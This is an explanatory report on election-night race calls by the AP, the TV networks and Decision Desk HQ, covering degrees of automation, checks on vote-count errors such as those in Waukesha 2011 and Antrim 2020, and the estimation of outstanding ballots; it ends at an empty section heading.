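# Automating election-night race calls: what software can decide and what people should

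## What a race call is and who makes it

A race call is a news organisation's statement that a candidate has won an election, made before officials certify the result. A decision desk is the team that makes race calls for a news organisation or data firm. Software already does much of the desk's work by gathering vote totals, flagging figures that look wrong and estimating the odds that the leading candidate will win. A newer question is whether software should also publish calls without a person approving them first, and the organisations concerned have said little publicly about how they answer it.

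Americans depend on race calls because no national body collects and releases election results. *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* (Sweedler, 2025) explains that thousands of local offices administer the vote under standards set by each state, many states offer no up-to-date tally of their own, and official certification typically takes weeks. The Associated Press (AP), a news organisation founded in 1846, has counted the vote in every presidential election since 1848.

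A race call has no legal force. Decision Desk HQ, a firm that sells results and calls to news outlets, told its customers in *For Our Clients and Those Who Follow Our Projections* (2024) that an election is officially decided only when election officials have finished their work and certified the winner, whatever any provider projects. A wrong call, one naming a candidate who did not win, therefore doesn't change the result. Concessions aren't binding either, and some candidates have withdrawn theirs. The desks have no shared rule for when to make a call. Each has its own methods and standards, according to KATC's *What is Decision Desk HQ*, and each news outlet chooses whose calls to carry.

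### The organisations

AP runs the largest of these operations, or close to it. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that AP planned to use more than 5,000 people for the 2024 general election, and that thousands of news organisations, including the New York Times, Univision, Google and Apple, relied on it to report who had won. Some outlets make no calls of their own. Singh (2026), in *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls*, reported for Reuters that the Wall Street Journal and the cable channel MS NOW relied solely on AP's calls in the 2026 midterms. PBS did too, and *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election* (Pratz, 2026) describes the same partnership at NPR, the public radio network.

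The large television networks have decision desks. ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN and Fox News all take their vote totals from AP for 2026 and 2028, but each desk analyses them independently, according to TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections*. According to Singh, Fox and CBS also use exit polls, early-vote totals and their own statistical models.

Decision Desk HQ, which launched in 2012, collects its own vote totals and covers contests far down the ballot, including school boards and local bond measures. Its customers include NewsNation, The Hill, Ballotpedia and the trading platform Robinhood, so its calls can affect trading as well as inform voters.

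### Declaring and projecting

AP uses the word "declare" for calling a winner, while most other desks use "project". In *How we declare winners*, updated just before the 2026 midterms, AP says it does not make projections or name apparent or likely winners. It calls a race only when the trailing candidates no longer have a path to victory.

NBC News' *How election data is collected*, written for the 2026 elections, defines projecting in nearly the same terms. A projection means the desk has determined that the trailing candidates cannot catch the leader. NBC's desk must be at least 99.5% confident, whereas Decision Desk HQ requires more than 99.9999%. Each figure implies a confidence threshold, the highest chance of error at which a desk may call a race. That is one in 200 for NBC and one in a million for Decision Desk HQ. AP's stated standard of 100% accuracy is an aim rather than a threshold,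 because a desk that calls races before every ballot is in cannot eliminate the chance of error.

The Associated Press (AP) bases its declarations partly on inference. It sometimes calls a statewide race the minute polls close, before there is a meaningful count, by combining voting history and registration figures with a voter survey (an exit poll or similar). AP regards this as confirming that a long-standing pattern has held. A statistician would probably call it a projection with a very small chance of error. In 2018, AP declared David Valadao the winner in California's 21st congressional district, and Decision Desk HQ projected that he would win. T.J. Cox won by 862 votes, and both organisations had to issue a retraction, the public withdrawal of a call.

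NBC has used graded labels for its calls, while AP has not. In 2020, NBC News distinguished a "projected winner" from an "apparent winner", whose lead was small enough that a recount or a correction to the reported totals might matter. In the same position, AP either calls the race or says nothing about who is likely to win. This difference matters more for software than the choice of verb, because a program producing AP-style calls only has to determine whether a race is over, while one producing graded labels has to sort races by the kind of doubt that remains.

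### One contest, from poll closing to certification

In an imagined race for governor, a Democrat faces a Republican in a state where a million people have voted. Polls close at 8 p.m. Neither AP nor NBC calls a race before its last polls are due to close. A call might come immediately after that in a lopsided race, meaning a contested one in which past results and current data point to a large margin. In this race, past results and current data don't point to a large margin, so the decision desk waits.

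By 9 p.m. the count feed, the stream of vote totals that a desk and its software receive, contains 300,000 votes. The Democrat has 180,000 and the Republican 120,000. A 20-point lead looks commanding, but this state counts mail ballots first, and since 2020 Democrats have been likelier than Republicans to vote by mail. The outstanding vote (ballots cast, or still able to arrive and count, that are not yet in the totals) comes to about 700,000. To draw level the Republican must win 380,000 of those, which is 54.3%. This percentage is the needed share. With two candidates, a lead of D votes and an outstanding vote of O, it works out as

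needed share = 1/2 + D / (2 × O)

Ballots cast in person on Election Day could easily split 56 to 44 for the Republican, who would then win by 24,000 votes. The race is close because a plausible split of the outstanding vote could change the winner, so AP would describe it as "too early to call".

At midnight the feed contains 850,000 votes, 450,000 for the Democrat and 400,000 for the Republican. The lead has shrunk from 20 points to just under six, but the Democrat is much safer than before because only 150,000 ballots remain and the share of them the Republican needs has risen to 66.7%. If those ballots come from counties where Republicans have never won close to two-thirds of the vote, the Republican has no realistic chance of winning and the desk can call the race. A computer can easily do the arithmetic, but whether the call is right depends on the estimate of how many ballots remain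 and the judgement of how they will split.

Suppose instead that the count is nearly complete and the candidates are a few hundred votes apart. AP would then call the race "too close to call", a label it has formally used since 2019 for races in which only provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots remain and no winner is clear. In 2020, NBC News used the same words to mean that its desk was statistically confident the final margin would be under five points. A website that merged labels from both desks without accounting for the difference would mislead its readers.

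Counting continues after the call. Officials deal with provisional and late ballots, and some states require a recount if the margin falls within a set range. AP may call a race that is headed for a recount if the lead in raw votes is large enough. It did so in Wisconsin in 2020, where Joe Biden led by less than one percentage point but by more than 20,000 votes, and a review in the state's two most populous counties moved the result by 87 votes. Certification comes last, in most contests weeks after the call, but hard contests can stay uncalled for a long time. PBS News' *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026) reported that a week after Election Day in 2026, more than a dozen key contests still had no call and the size of the Democrats' majorities in both chambers of Congress remained unsettled.

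### How many races there are

Contests like those are a small part of the work. Before the 2024 general election, AP expected to declare winners in nearly 2,000 uncontested races and about 4,500 contested ones, according to WHYY's *If the polls just closed, how can AP already declare a winner?*. A race is uncontested if it has no more candidates on the ballot than seats to fill, as when a district elects three legislators from three candidates. On these figures, about three in ten of AP's calls that night required no analysis of votes.

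Other published totals differ a little. The Anchorage Daily News gave 6,823 winners for the same election, and AP has since put the contested races at "more than 5,000". For 2026, the closest figure is AP's statement that it declares winners in about 5,000 contested races in a general election, which is a typical number rather than a count for that November. AP declared winners in more than 11,000 races during the 2026 primary season, according to PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026). AP's count for the 2024 primaries was just over 2,500, but it covered only contested elections, so comparing the two numbers is a poor measure of growth.

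Races further down the ballot are more likely to have an obvious winner. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of uncontested elections, 2024* covered 40,646 elections held on 5 November 2024 and found that 64.5% were uncontested; in Iowa, 85% were. A firm that promises a result for every school board therefore has a strong reason to let software call the easy contests, but a much weaker reason to let it call Senate races.

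### Four degrees of automation

The term "automated race calls" covers several arrangements, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens if no person acts.

| Degree | What the software does | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Display | Shows totals, estimates, probabilities and warnings | No call |
| 2. Recommend | Proposes a call, which a person must approve | No call |
| 3. Call unless stopped | Announces a call internally and publishes it unless a person objects in time | The call goes out |
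| 4. Call alone | Publishes as soon as its rule is satisfied | The call goes out |

A recommended call belongs to the second degree. An automated call, which software publishes without a person approving it first, belongs to the third or fourth. One organisation can use different degrees for different contests. For example, people might decide a Senate race while a program publishes the calls for uncontested seats.

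The Associated Press (AP) attributes its calls to a Decision Team of political reporters and editors, data scientists, analysts and opinion researchers, nearly all of them full-time employees. Editors must sign off on every call for president, Senate and governor, and on significant House races, according to *How the AP calls election winners and why it matters*, a Q&A from the 2025 election. The Q&A does not mention artificial intelligence or any program that proposes or publishes calls. It says AP will not use a national statistical model to determine which party has won the House or Senate, and instead counts seats as it calls them. AP's statement in *Our role in U.S. Elections* that it does not rely on "technology short cuts" refers to counting the vote, not to deciding races.

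AP has therefore clearly documented only the first degree. An organisation that processes as many as 21,000 vote updates an hour must have software that shows its race callers where to look, and software that ranks races by how settled they appear is already close to recommending calls. AP has not disclosed whether its software ranks races this way, or how it handles uncontested races, where the sign-off rule for major offices mostly does not apply and a person's approval would add least.

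NBC has disclosed more about its checks than about its calls. Software and analysts both trigger alerts when incoming votes look inconsistent, and the desk uses statistical models "to decide when races can be projected". A model that reports when a race has passed 99.5% is in effect recommending a call, although NBC does not describe it that way. For the 2018 midterms, NBC News required every senior analyst, the director of elections and a senior news executive to agree before making a call. Its 2026 account does not repeat that rule. The public descriptions of Fox's and CBS's methods list modelling among other ingredients, so it is unclear whether a model prompts a call or only informs the discussion. For ABC and CNN, the only public description is a statement that their desks work independently.

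Decision Desk HQ gives the most detail, but its descriptions are not fully consistent. In 2024 it said that at least two of the three members of its call team, plus its director of data science, had to sign off before any projection, assisted by a peer-reviewed model. That is the first degree, or the second if the model proposes the call. The firm presented this as its process for all of the more than 30,000 elections it was covering that November. If about 35% of those were contested, as in Ballotpedia's larger set, the director would have had to approve over 10,000 calls, or more than seven a minute for 24 hours. The team could have called many small contests at a glance once results were complete, and may have approved them in batches, but it is still hard to see how the rule applied in full to each one. The firm's 2026 answers to common questions say that projections are "based on statistical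 modeling" and do not mention sign-offs, while Decision Desk HQ's *About DDHQ* adds expert review. The firm also publishes a live probability for each race, the Election Pulse, but keeps it separate from its calls.

A small results site called Akashic has published the only clear example of the fourth degree. Its *Live results* describes a rule that marks a race as called when the leader's margin over the strongest rival exceeds a deliberately high estimate of the votes remaining. In the imagined governor's race, this test would fail at midnight because the lead of 50,000 is smaller than the 150,000 ballots outstanding, and the call would come much later than a decision desk's. The site also limits its coverage for safety. In 2026 it reported no House races live, covered only a few states whose data it had tested, and never let software call a ranked-choice contest, where later preferences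 can overturn a first-round lead. A named person must approve any projection, as distinct from an arithmetical call. Akashic still allows for retractions, because the vote totals or the estimate of remaining votes could be wrong.

None of these organisations has described the third degree, in which a call goes out unless somebody stops it. A different kind of automation is already routine once a call has been made. NPR (2024) explained that the check marks in its online results update automatically when AP makes a call. A person at AP has approved that call, so it is not automated in the sense used here, but nobody at NPR has to approve it again before readers see it. A mistaken AP call would also appear automatically on NPR's results page.

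## Checking the vote count before software acts on it

A decision desk's estimates all start from the votes already counted. If those totals are wrong, software can do every later step correctly and still name the wrong winner.

### From the scanner to the count feed

A vote total usually begins in a ballot scanner. In Antrim County, Michigan, which published badly wrong results in 2020, each scanner stores its count on a memory card and prints a paper copy, the poll tape, when the polls close. Local workers take both to the county office. Staff there load the cards into an election management system, which adds up the precinct counts and generates a report that staff post on the county website. Halderman (2021) traced these steps in detail in *Analysis of the Antrim County, Michigan November 2020 Election Incident*.

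AP collects vote totals in four ways, according to an AP article that Newsday carried before the 2024 election. About 4,000 local reporters go to county election offices, and to some cities and towns, and phone in results or submit them electronically as officials release them. Some officials send AP a data feed. Automated tools read results from government websites, and clerks monitor those sites and type in what they find. A vote entry centre of 800 to 900 people handles the incoming results. AP then puts the results into a standard format and sends them to its customers. Updates peak at 21,000 an hour, or nearly six a second.

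Each route can introduce errors. A reporter can swap two candidates' totals, a clerk can type an extra zero, and a program that reads websites can pick up test data that a state has posted by mistake. AP therefore aims for at least two sources, and often three, according to its page *Counting the vote*. On general election nights it may have five or six for a county and can choose the most accurate and up to date.

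More sources help only if they are independent. A county's website, its data feed and the printout it hands to AP's reporter may all come from the same database. Comparing them would expose a typing error at AP but not the county's own mistakes.

AP also tests figures as they arrive. Cheddar reported that in 2020, a county total that exceeded the number of registered voters set off an alert on the clerk's screen and called a supervisor. Other checks compared new figures with the county's voting history. Don Rehill, then AP's director of vote tabulation, told Easton in *Understanding the election* that questionable figures could enter the system only after a supervisor confirmed them. By 2024, AP had dozens of automated checks and full-time researchers looking for anomalies. But David Scott, who runs AP's elections operation, acknowledged to Meir (2024) in *How does AP count the vote?* that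 an error occasionally gets past both election officials and AP.

### What to hold when a check fails

These checks control which figures enter the count. Software that publishes calls also needs rules for which calls must wait when a check fails, and AP's accounts don't describe any. One workable principle would be to hold every call the suspected fault could have affected, and no others.

Holding a county would mean setting aside its suspect figures and treating its ballots as outstanding. Software could still call races in which the leader would be safe without that county's votes. Holding a race would mean publishing no automated call in it until a person clears the problem. A fault in the feed itself would be a reason to hold all automated calls. White's *How AP counts the vote* explains that AP has reporters in New England's towns and cities, so the smallest unit to hold there would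 be the town.

Holding one county's results can mean holding the race call. In the imagined governor's race, the Democrat led by 50,000 votes at midnight with 150,000 ballots outstanding. If a county with 60,000 counted votes, 36,000 of them for the Democrat, then fails a check and is set aside, the lead falls to 38,000 and the outstanding vote rises to 210,000. The share of outstanding ballots the trailing candidate needs to catch up drops from 66.7% to 59.0%, so the race is no longer ready to call. If the Democrat had led by 300,000, the outstanding ballots could not have changed the winner even with the county set aside.

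| Warning sign | Proposed test | Proposed hold |
|---|---|---|
| Falling total | A candidate or county has fewer votes than in the last update | The county, until another source confirms the lower figure |
| Turnout too high | Votes exceed registered voters or ballots cast | The county |
| Swapped candidates | The result looks normal only if two candidates' totals change places | The county, in every race on its ballot |
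| Missing town | An expected town or precinct is absent or has no votes | The county, plus any race the town could decide |
| Sources disagree | Two current sources give different totals | The county, or the race if the gap could change the leader |
| Implausible shift | The result is far from past results | The county, or the race if several counties shift together |
| Stale data | Updates stop for longer than expected | The county, or all automated calls if the whole feed stops |
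| Test data | Votes for candidates appear before polls close, or carry a test label | All automated calls that rely on that source |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A total often falls because officials have fixed a mistake, so the new figure may be right and the software shouldn't automatically keep the old one. A shift across several counties may be a real change in how people are voting. It should still stop an automated call, because either the data are wrong or the past results behind the software's estimates are a poor guide to this election.

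The registration test mainly catches large overcounts, such as those caused by an extra zero. It is also less reliable in states that let people register on Election Day, because the list from the day before may leave out some voters.

Stale data are hard to recognise in a single county because a long gap between updates may only mean that the next results have not been loaded yet. Antrim's staff, for example, loaded no memory cards between 2:05 and 3:36 a.m. on election night in 2020. Stale data are easier to recognise in a national feed, since a minute without updates at AP's peak rate would mean that about 350 were missing.

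If sensitive checks raised an alarm on one update in a hundred, supervisors would have as many as 210 alarms an hour to clear. They would do better to start with those that could affect a call than to take them in order of arrival.

### Waukesha County, 2011

On 5 April 2011, Wisconsin voters chose between David Prosser, a conservative justice on the state Supreme Court, and JoAnne Kloppenburg, an assistant attorney general. The next day Kloppenburg led by 204 votes, 740,090 to 739,886, with "100 percent of precincts reporting", according to the Associated Press' *Wis. Supreme Court challenger declares victory* (2011).

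A day later the Waukesha County clerk, Kathy Nickolaus, announced that her election-night results had left out the city of Brookfield, where Prosser had won 10,859 votes and Kloppenburg 3,456, a difference of 7,403. The counties' final totals put Prosser ahead by 7,316 votes (Richmond, *Canvass shows conservative wins Wisconsin Supreme Court race*, 2011). A recount reduced his lead to 7,006 (Associated Press, *Recount finds incumbent Prosser wins Wis. Supreme Court seat*, 2011).

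Nickolaus first said she had entered Brookfield's totals but failed to save them. An investigator for the state's election agency concluded that she had probably uploaded a blank template instead of the completed one. The two files had the same name and were in the same folder, according to Election Academy's *Two Life Lessons for Election Administrators in the Wisconsin GAB Waukesha Report* (2011), which draws on the investigation.

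A turnout check did not reveal the missing votes. Nickolaus told reporters she had no reason to think votes were missing because her figures showed turnout of 42%, compared with the usual 30% for a spring election (Bauer and Antlfinger, 2011, *Vote-counting error rocks Wisconsin court race*).

Comparing Waukesha's turnout with another county's would have given only a weak warning. National Review pointed out that AP's figures showed 110,000 voters in Waukesha, down from 180,000 the previous November. That is 61% of November's turnout, compared with nearly 90% in Dane County. Adding Brookfield's 14,315 votes raises Waukesha only to 69%, so the correct total would have looked suspicious too.

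A check for missing towns would have caught the omission only if the software had results for each town, and Waukesha had posted only a countywide total. The investigator, whose conclusions Election Law Blog published, found that posting results by ward would have exposed the error that night, and that having a second person verify the results very likely would have too. Brookfield's city clerk had also given the correct totals to a local reporter, who published them within hours. A program that compared the county's figures with those from its cities could have found the problem before Kloppenburg declared victory.

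The label "100 percent of precincts reporting" is particularly dangerous for software. A rule that treated the label as proof that no votes remained would have called the race for Kloppenburg. As AP explained before the 2020 election, a precinct can count as having reported before it has released all its results.

Small errors also mattered because the lead was only 204 votes. One ward in New Berlin initially reported 37 votes for Prosser instead of 237, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Uncounted votes give Prosser lead* (2011). In Winnebago County, the county website had 710 more votes for Prosser than AP did and 466 more for Kloppenburg. According to local coverage quoted by Daily Kos, the county's figures would give Prosser a statewide lead of 40 votes. Under the rule proposed here for sources that disagree, software would have held off on calling the race.

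Counties still sometimes leave ballots out of their results. In November 2026, Latah County, Idaho, omitted 2,342 ballots (Pace, 2026, *Latah County omits 2,342 ballots in election results*). An Ohio county found that its final tally had left out more than 2,500 ballots, and adding them flipped a legislative seat (ABC News, 2026, *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted*). Any call of that race based on the earlier tally would have been wrong. Comparing the tally with a separate record of how many people voted, such as the number who signed in at the polls or returned mail ballots, can catch such omissions.

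### Antrim County, 2020

Antrim County's system generated its first results at 4:09 a.m. on 4 November 2020. They showed Joe Biden ahead by 26 points, with 7,769 votes to Donald Trump's 4,509. In the final count, Trump won the county by 24 points, with 9,748 votes to Biden's 5,960.

Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, investigated at the request of state officials and traced the error to a late ballot correction. The voting system numbers every choice on every ballot in one sequence, taking the county's townships in alphabetical order. In October the county corrected a school board contest in Central Lake, which added a line for a write-in candidate and moved every later number up by one. Staff updated the central system but not most of the scanners' memory cards.

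In the affected townships, the central system then counted votes for Trump as votes for Biden and votes for the Libertarian candidate, Jo Jorgensen, as votes for Trump. It did not count most votes for Biden. The operator saw a message that each of these cards had loaded successfully. Halderman reproduced the published presidential results exactly by counting the cards with the mismatched numbering, which is strong evidence for this explanation.

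Comparing the vote total with the number of registered voters would have missed the error, because the 12,423 presidential votes in the results were about 56% of that number. Comparing the website with the county's printout would have missed it too, because both came from the same system. Comparing the result with past elections would have caught it. Halderman found that the discrepancies were obvious and that county staff apparently had not reviewed the results closely before posting them.

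The test for swapped candidates would also have raised an alarm, but software should not have swapped the totals back. That would have given Trump 62.5% and Biden 36.3%, close to their final shares of 61.1% and 37.4%. The result would have looked convincing, but it would still have been missing about 3,500 votes. The correct response was to hold Antrim's figures in every race and have someone consult the poll tapes, which had the right presidential totals.

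The hold would have mattered more in some races than in others. The error moved the presidential margin in Antrim by 7,048 votes, far less than Biden's eventual lead of about 154,000 in Michigan. In a state legislative district, where one county can supply a large part of the vote, the same error could easily produce a wrong call.

The first correction introduced another mistake. Staff entered results from the poll tapes by hand but did not remove the old figures for three scanners, so the new report on 5 November included both. Its presidential total was 17,327, although voters had cast only 16,044 ballots. The report would again have passed a registration check, because the county had 22,082 registered voters. Comparing the total with the number of ballots cast would have exposed the error, provided that number came from the poll tapes or another record outside the faulty database. The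 next day the county removed the duplicates, which correctly lowered the presidential total by 1,378.

Manual entry also left votes out of other contests. The results the county certified on 6 November had 13,561 votes for the two state representative candidates, only 85% as many as for president. On 21 November the county raised that figure to 15,514. Software could look for such gaps by comparing vote totals across contests on the same ballot. This would usefully add to the other checks because the presidential totals were already correct by then.

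### Test data shown to the public

In October 2024, more than a week before the election, the Pennsylvania television station WNEP accidentally aired results showing Kamala Harris winning the state. The station said the numbers were randomly generated to help news organisations test their equipment, according to Lead Stories' *Pennsylvania ABC News Affiliate WNEP-TV Did Not Air Authentic Results* (2024). PolitiFact reported that some social media users presented them as proof of a rigged election. AP sends its customers random test data in the weeks before an election, so software that receives its feed has to handle many realistic but false results.

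Election offices have the same problem. In October 2026 a system update exposed the Oregon Secretary of State's test results site to search engines, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon election test data accidentally exposed to public internet, search engines*. A program searching for official results could have used such a site instead of the real one.

The simplest protection is for software to reject any votes for candidates that arrive before the polls close. This would have caught the Pennsylvania numbers and any Oregon test results it read before Election Day. Counts of returned mail ballots do legitimately appear earlier, but they don't contain results. Because this check can't catch test data that leak after the polls close, every test message also needs a label, and the live system should reject any message that carries it. If either check catches something, the software should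 hold every automated call that relies on that source, because other test figures may already be in the count.

### One count for five networks

Until recently, the large television networks used two national counts. Fox News had used AP's since 2017, while ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN used data from Edison Research through a consortium of news organisations. In October 2025, AP announced that those four would join Fox in using AP's count for 2026 and 2028, TheWrap reported. The major broadcast networks had not all used the same vendor since 2016, according to Axios (2025). OpenAI has since agreed to use AP's count through the 2028 general election, according to the announcement in Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026).

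Separate decision desks are a weak defence against an error in data they all share. If five desks each had a one-in-200 chance of making a particular wrong call, and their mistakes were fully independent, all five would make it about once in 320 billion races. But if the shared count contained a convincing error once in 10,000 races, all five could be wrong that often. Both rates are only illustrations, and real desks' mistakes are not fully independent. Still, agreement among five networks is mostly evidence about their analysis and only weak evidence that the count is right.

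Automation would make an error in a shared vote feed spread faster. A person who doubts a county's total can phone the county before approving a race call, but programs with similar rules and the same feed could all publish calls based on the error within seconds.

News organisations have shared a vote count before, with mixed results. Six of them created the Voter News Service in 1993 to conduct exit polls and count votes. The service had failures in 2000, including a faulty total from Volusia County, Florida, and again in 2002. The six organisations then disbanded it, and five networks signed contracts to use AP's count through 2008, according to the Southeast Missourian's *AP contracted to count votes on election night*.

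The case for the new arrangement is stronger than that history suggests. AP has reporters at nearly every county election office, and about half of those who worked on a recent general election had at least ten years' experience with AP. A second network of that size would be expensive and might not catch the worst errors. The mistakes in Waukesha and Antrim happened inside county offices, so a rival count could have copied them. AP argues that news organisations should work together to give voters a single trusted source at a time of widespread misinformation. A single count at least means that viewers don't see different totals on different channels.

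Customers can also check the data themselves. NBC News says its quality control includes checking that totals agree across sources and comparing them with past results. If analysts at five networks examine the same figures and report anything odd to AP, they may catch a mistake sooner than a smaller group would.

Sharing a count therefore seems reasonable as long as the desks can still detect its errors. For contested races, an automated call should require confirmation from a source independent of AP, such as the state's or county's own website. Decision Desk HQ is another possible source because it collects returns itself, partly with tools that read websites, according to its *Elections DDHQ Covers*. If its count matched AP's, an entry error at either organisation would be less likely. But both could have copied a mistake from the same county website, so the software would still need to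 compare the result with past elections and, where possible, with totals from individual towns.

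## Estimating the votes still to be counted

A decision desk can use checked totals to see where the race stands, but a call depends on the ballots those totals don't yet include. If the desk misjudges how many remain or how they will split, it can call the race wrongly.

### The needed share and arithmetical certainty

Suppose the leader is ahead by L votes and R ballots are outstanding, all of them for one of two candidates. If the trailing candidate wins a share s of those ballots, that candidate gains sR votes and the leader gains (1 − s)R. To finish ahead, the trailing candidate must gain more than L votes on the leader:

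sR − (1 − s)R > L

Dividing by R and rearranging gives

s > 1/2 + L / (2R)

The right-hand side is the needed-share formula used for the imagined governor's race, with L and R in place of D and O. If the trailing candidate wins exactly that share, the race is tied. Only the ratio of L to R matters, so a lead of 500 with 1,000 ballots left is as safe by this measure as a lead of 50,000 with 100,000 left. In both cases the trailing candidate needs more than 75% to win. If some outstanding ballots are blank or go to minor candidates, the leader is slightly safer than the formula indicates, because those ballots don't narrow the gap.

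When L is greater than R, the needed share exceeds 100% and no split of the remaining ballots can change the winner. This follows from arithmetic, without any assumption about how people voted, but it depends on a reliable upper limit on R. In Waukesha County in 2011, R appeared to be zero while 14,315 votes from Brookfield were missing from the count.

Desks make most of their important calls before that point, based on statistical confidence. L is still smaller than R, but the trailing candidate is likely to fall so far short of the needed share of the remaining ballots that the chance of a comeback is smaller than the desk's confidence threshold allows.

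Underestimating R is riskier than overestimating it. An overestimate makes the needed share too low, which delays the call. An underestimate makes the needed share too high, so the leader looks safer than they are and the desk may name the wrong winner. Software that publishes calls should therefore use a figure near the top of the plausible range for R, as Akashic does with its deliberately high estimate.

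### Why early returns are not a random sample

A random sample of 1,000 ballots from a whole state would estimate the result with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Partial election returns contain far more ballots but can still give a badly wrong estimate, because the order in which they arrive is strongly related to how people voted.

In *How the Decision Desk Works*, a tutorial written for NBC's desk, Trussler (2023) uses an invented state of 15 counties to show the problem. The Democrat eventually wins 58.2% of the vote but has only 27.8% of the 7,773 votes in the first update, mainly because most of them came from two heavily Republican counties. A desk that used the current statewide share as its forecast would not get close to the final result until the 12th or 13th of 18 updates.

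The order in which places report can make a partial count overstate or understate a candidate's support. Rural precincts generally report before urban ones (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020, *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post*). *Reading the Count* (Coelho, 2026) uses official records to rebuild, minute by minute, the count in Brazil's presidential runoff of October 2026. With 0.25% of polling sections counted, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had 57.7% of the vote, because most of those sections were abroad. Between 14% and 46% counted, his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, led by up to a point, but Lula won by 3.57 points.

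State rules on mail ballots also delay the count. The National Press Foundation's *The Vote Count, Exit Polls and How Elections Are Called* says that 40% of the votes in Washington state, 30% in California and 25% in Arizona go uncounted until at least the day after the election. *Blue Shift in 2020 Election* (2021), which uses returns published by the New York Times, found that the "overtime vote", meaning votes reported after election night, was about as large in 2016, before the pandemic, as in 2020.

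### Why precincts reporting is not votes counted

For years, news organisations measured the progress of a count by the percentage of precincts that had reported. According to an AP explanation carried by Newsday, this figure has become unreliable, partly because precincts vary in size. Mail and early ballots are a bigger problem, because some states put them all into one precinct and others leave them out of the precinct figure, so a state can appear finished while many ballots are still uncounted.

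The figure can also make a count look as if it has barely started. In WFDD's *How a political race can be called with just 2% of precincts*, published on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, Elon University political scientist Jason Husser explained how AP can name a winner long before officials have counted every vote. The North Carolina public radio station illustrated the piece with a picture of Roy Cooper, the Democrat who had just won the state's Senate race by nearly 20 points (Bitzer, *Beyond the Cooper Landslide*, 2026).

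A figure like "2% of precincts" may be a poor guide to how many votes have been counted, as North Carolina's early vote shows. About 2.8 million people had voted before Election Day, according to *In North Carolina, it's in the numbers, not just the polling* (Mills, 2026). Mills expected roughly 970,000 more registered Democrats and Republicans to vote on the day, plus an unknown number of unaffiliated voters, so the early ballots were very probably more than half the total. The state's early totals were due at about 8 p.m. (Mills, 2026, *North Carolina early vote cheat sheet*), so a results screen could have shown most of the votes with almost no precincts reporting.

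A call at that stage can be sound because of the share of remaining votes the trailing candidate would need. A 20-point lead among 2.8 million ballots is 560,000 votes. If another 1.6 million ballots were still to come (a guess for illustration), the trailing candidate would need 67.5% of them to catch up. Election Day voters in a state as evenly divided as North Carolina would be very unlikely to split that way after such an early vote.

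NPR stopped showing precincts reporting for major statewide races in 2020, according to Michigan Public (2020). AP now instead publishes the percentage of the expected vote that has been counted. AP first estimates the total vote from turnout in past elections, population changes, registration and how competitive the race is. It improves the estimate with early voting figures before the polls close, and with actual returns and officials' turnout reports afterwards.

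The expected vote is still an estimate, and revising it can matter more than new votes do. In AP's example, a state's officials first estimate turnout at one million, then correct it to 1.2 million. If 900,000 votes are in, the share counted falls from 90% to 75%, and the outstanding vote triples from 100,000 to 300,000. If the leader is ahead by 50,000, the trailing candidate now needs 58.3% of the outstanding vote instead of 75%, so a race that looked finished could be open again although nobody's vote total has changed.

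### Building an estimate step by step

Trussler's tutorial builds up a model in stages, and the same stages appear in most published methods.

A decision desk starts with a baseline from past results. Democrats usually win 80 to 90% of the vote in Philadelphia, so if the desk has no votes from the city yet, the statewide average would be a poor estimate of how it will vote.

The model then measures the shift, which is the change from the baseline in places that have reported. Shifts tend to be similar across a state. In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro's share in the 2022 governor's race was about seven points higher than Joe Biden's in 2020, and the gain was fairly even from county to county. In the invented state, the first five counties to report averaged 2.4 points more Democratic than their baselines. That average depends heavily on one county, which moved by 11.6 points, while the other four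 moved by less than a point each.

Trussler's code reverses the sign of this shift, so it makes the uncounted counties less Democratic instead of more. The estimates still start only a little low and stay roughly right all night, which shows how much of the accuracy comes from the baseline, and that a model can produce plausible numbers despite a mistake.

Next, the model projects the shift onto uncounted places and multiplies each projected share by expected turnout. In the tutorial, expected turnout starts as a guess of 95% of the previous election's. By the 12th update, four counties have finished counting, with turnout at 68%, 70%, 88% and 91% of their earlier totals, and the model replaces the guess with their average of 79%. Until a county reports that it has finished, Trussler treats any figure for its remaining votes as a guess.

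Assuming a uniform shift is often too simple. In 2020, suburban counties shifted much more than rural ones. NBC's desk therefore divides states into groups of similar counties, which it calls strata, and estimates shift and turnout separately in each. It can also treat a county's mail ballots and Election Day ballots as separate counties. Trussler says separating them is right in principle but calls the data for it "horrendous", and reports that the models built on it worked in "maybe 3 states". Even mail ballots from one county can differ depending on when they arrived, which Trussler gives as the reason Fox News called Arizona too early in 2020.

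The method gives a forecast for the imagined governor's race, where the Democrat leads by 50,000 votes at midnight with 150,000 ballots still to be counted. Suppose the last Republican candidate won 60% of the in-person vote and 40% of the mail vote in the counties concerned, and that the places already counted have moved two points towards the Democrat since then.

| Outstanding ballots | Number | Republican share last time | Projected share | Projected Republican votes |
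|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 120,000 | 60% | 58% | 69,600 |
| Mail | 30,000 | 40% | 38% | 11,400 |
| Total | 150,000 | 56% | 54% | 81,000 |

The Republican would finish with 481,000 votes to the Democrat's 519,000. The projected share of 54% is well short of the 66.7% needed, but a desk can't tell how safe the gap is until it knows how far off such projections tend to be.

The last stage is to estimate the uncertainty range. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes a random sample, which the votes counted so far are not, so NBC's desk runs its models on old elections and measures how far the estimate was from the final result at each point in the night. In 500 simulated runs of the invented election, the standard deviation of the error in the margin fell from 1.6 points at the first update to 1.0 at the ninth and 0.3 at the 17th.

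If past errors in the Republican share of outstanding ballots followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, the 12.7-point gap in the governor's race would be more than four standard deviations, and the chance of a Republican win would be about one in 80,000. With the same forecast but a standard deviation of five points, the chance would be about one in 180, which is too high for NBC's 99.5% rule. Real errors also produce extreme misses more often than a bell curve does, so the one in 80,000 figure can't be taken literally.

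### From sample precincts to the Washington Post's model

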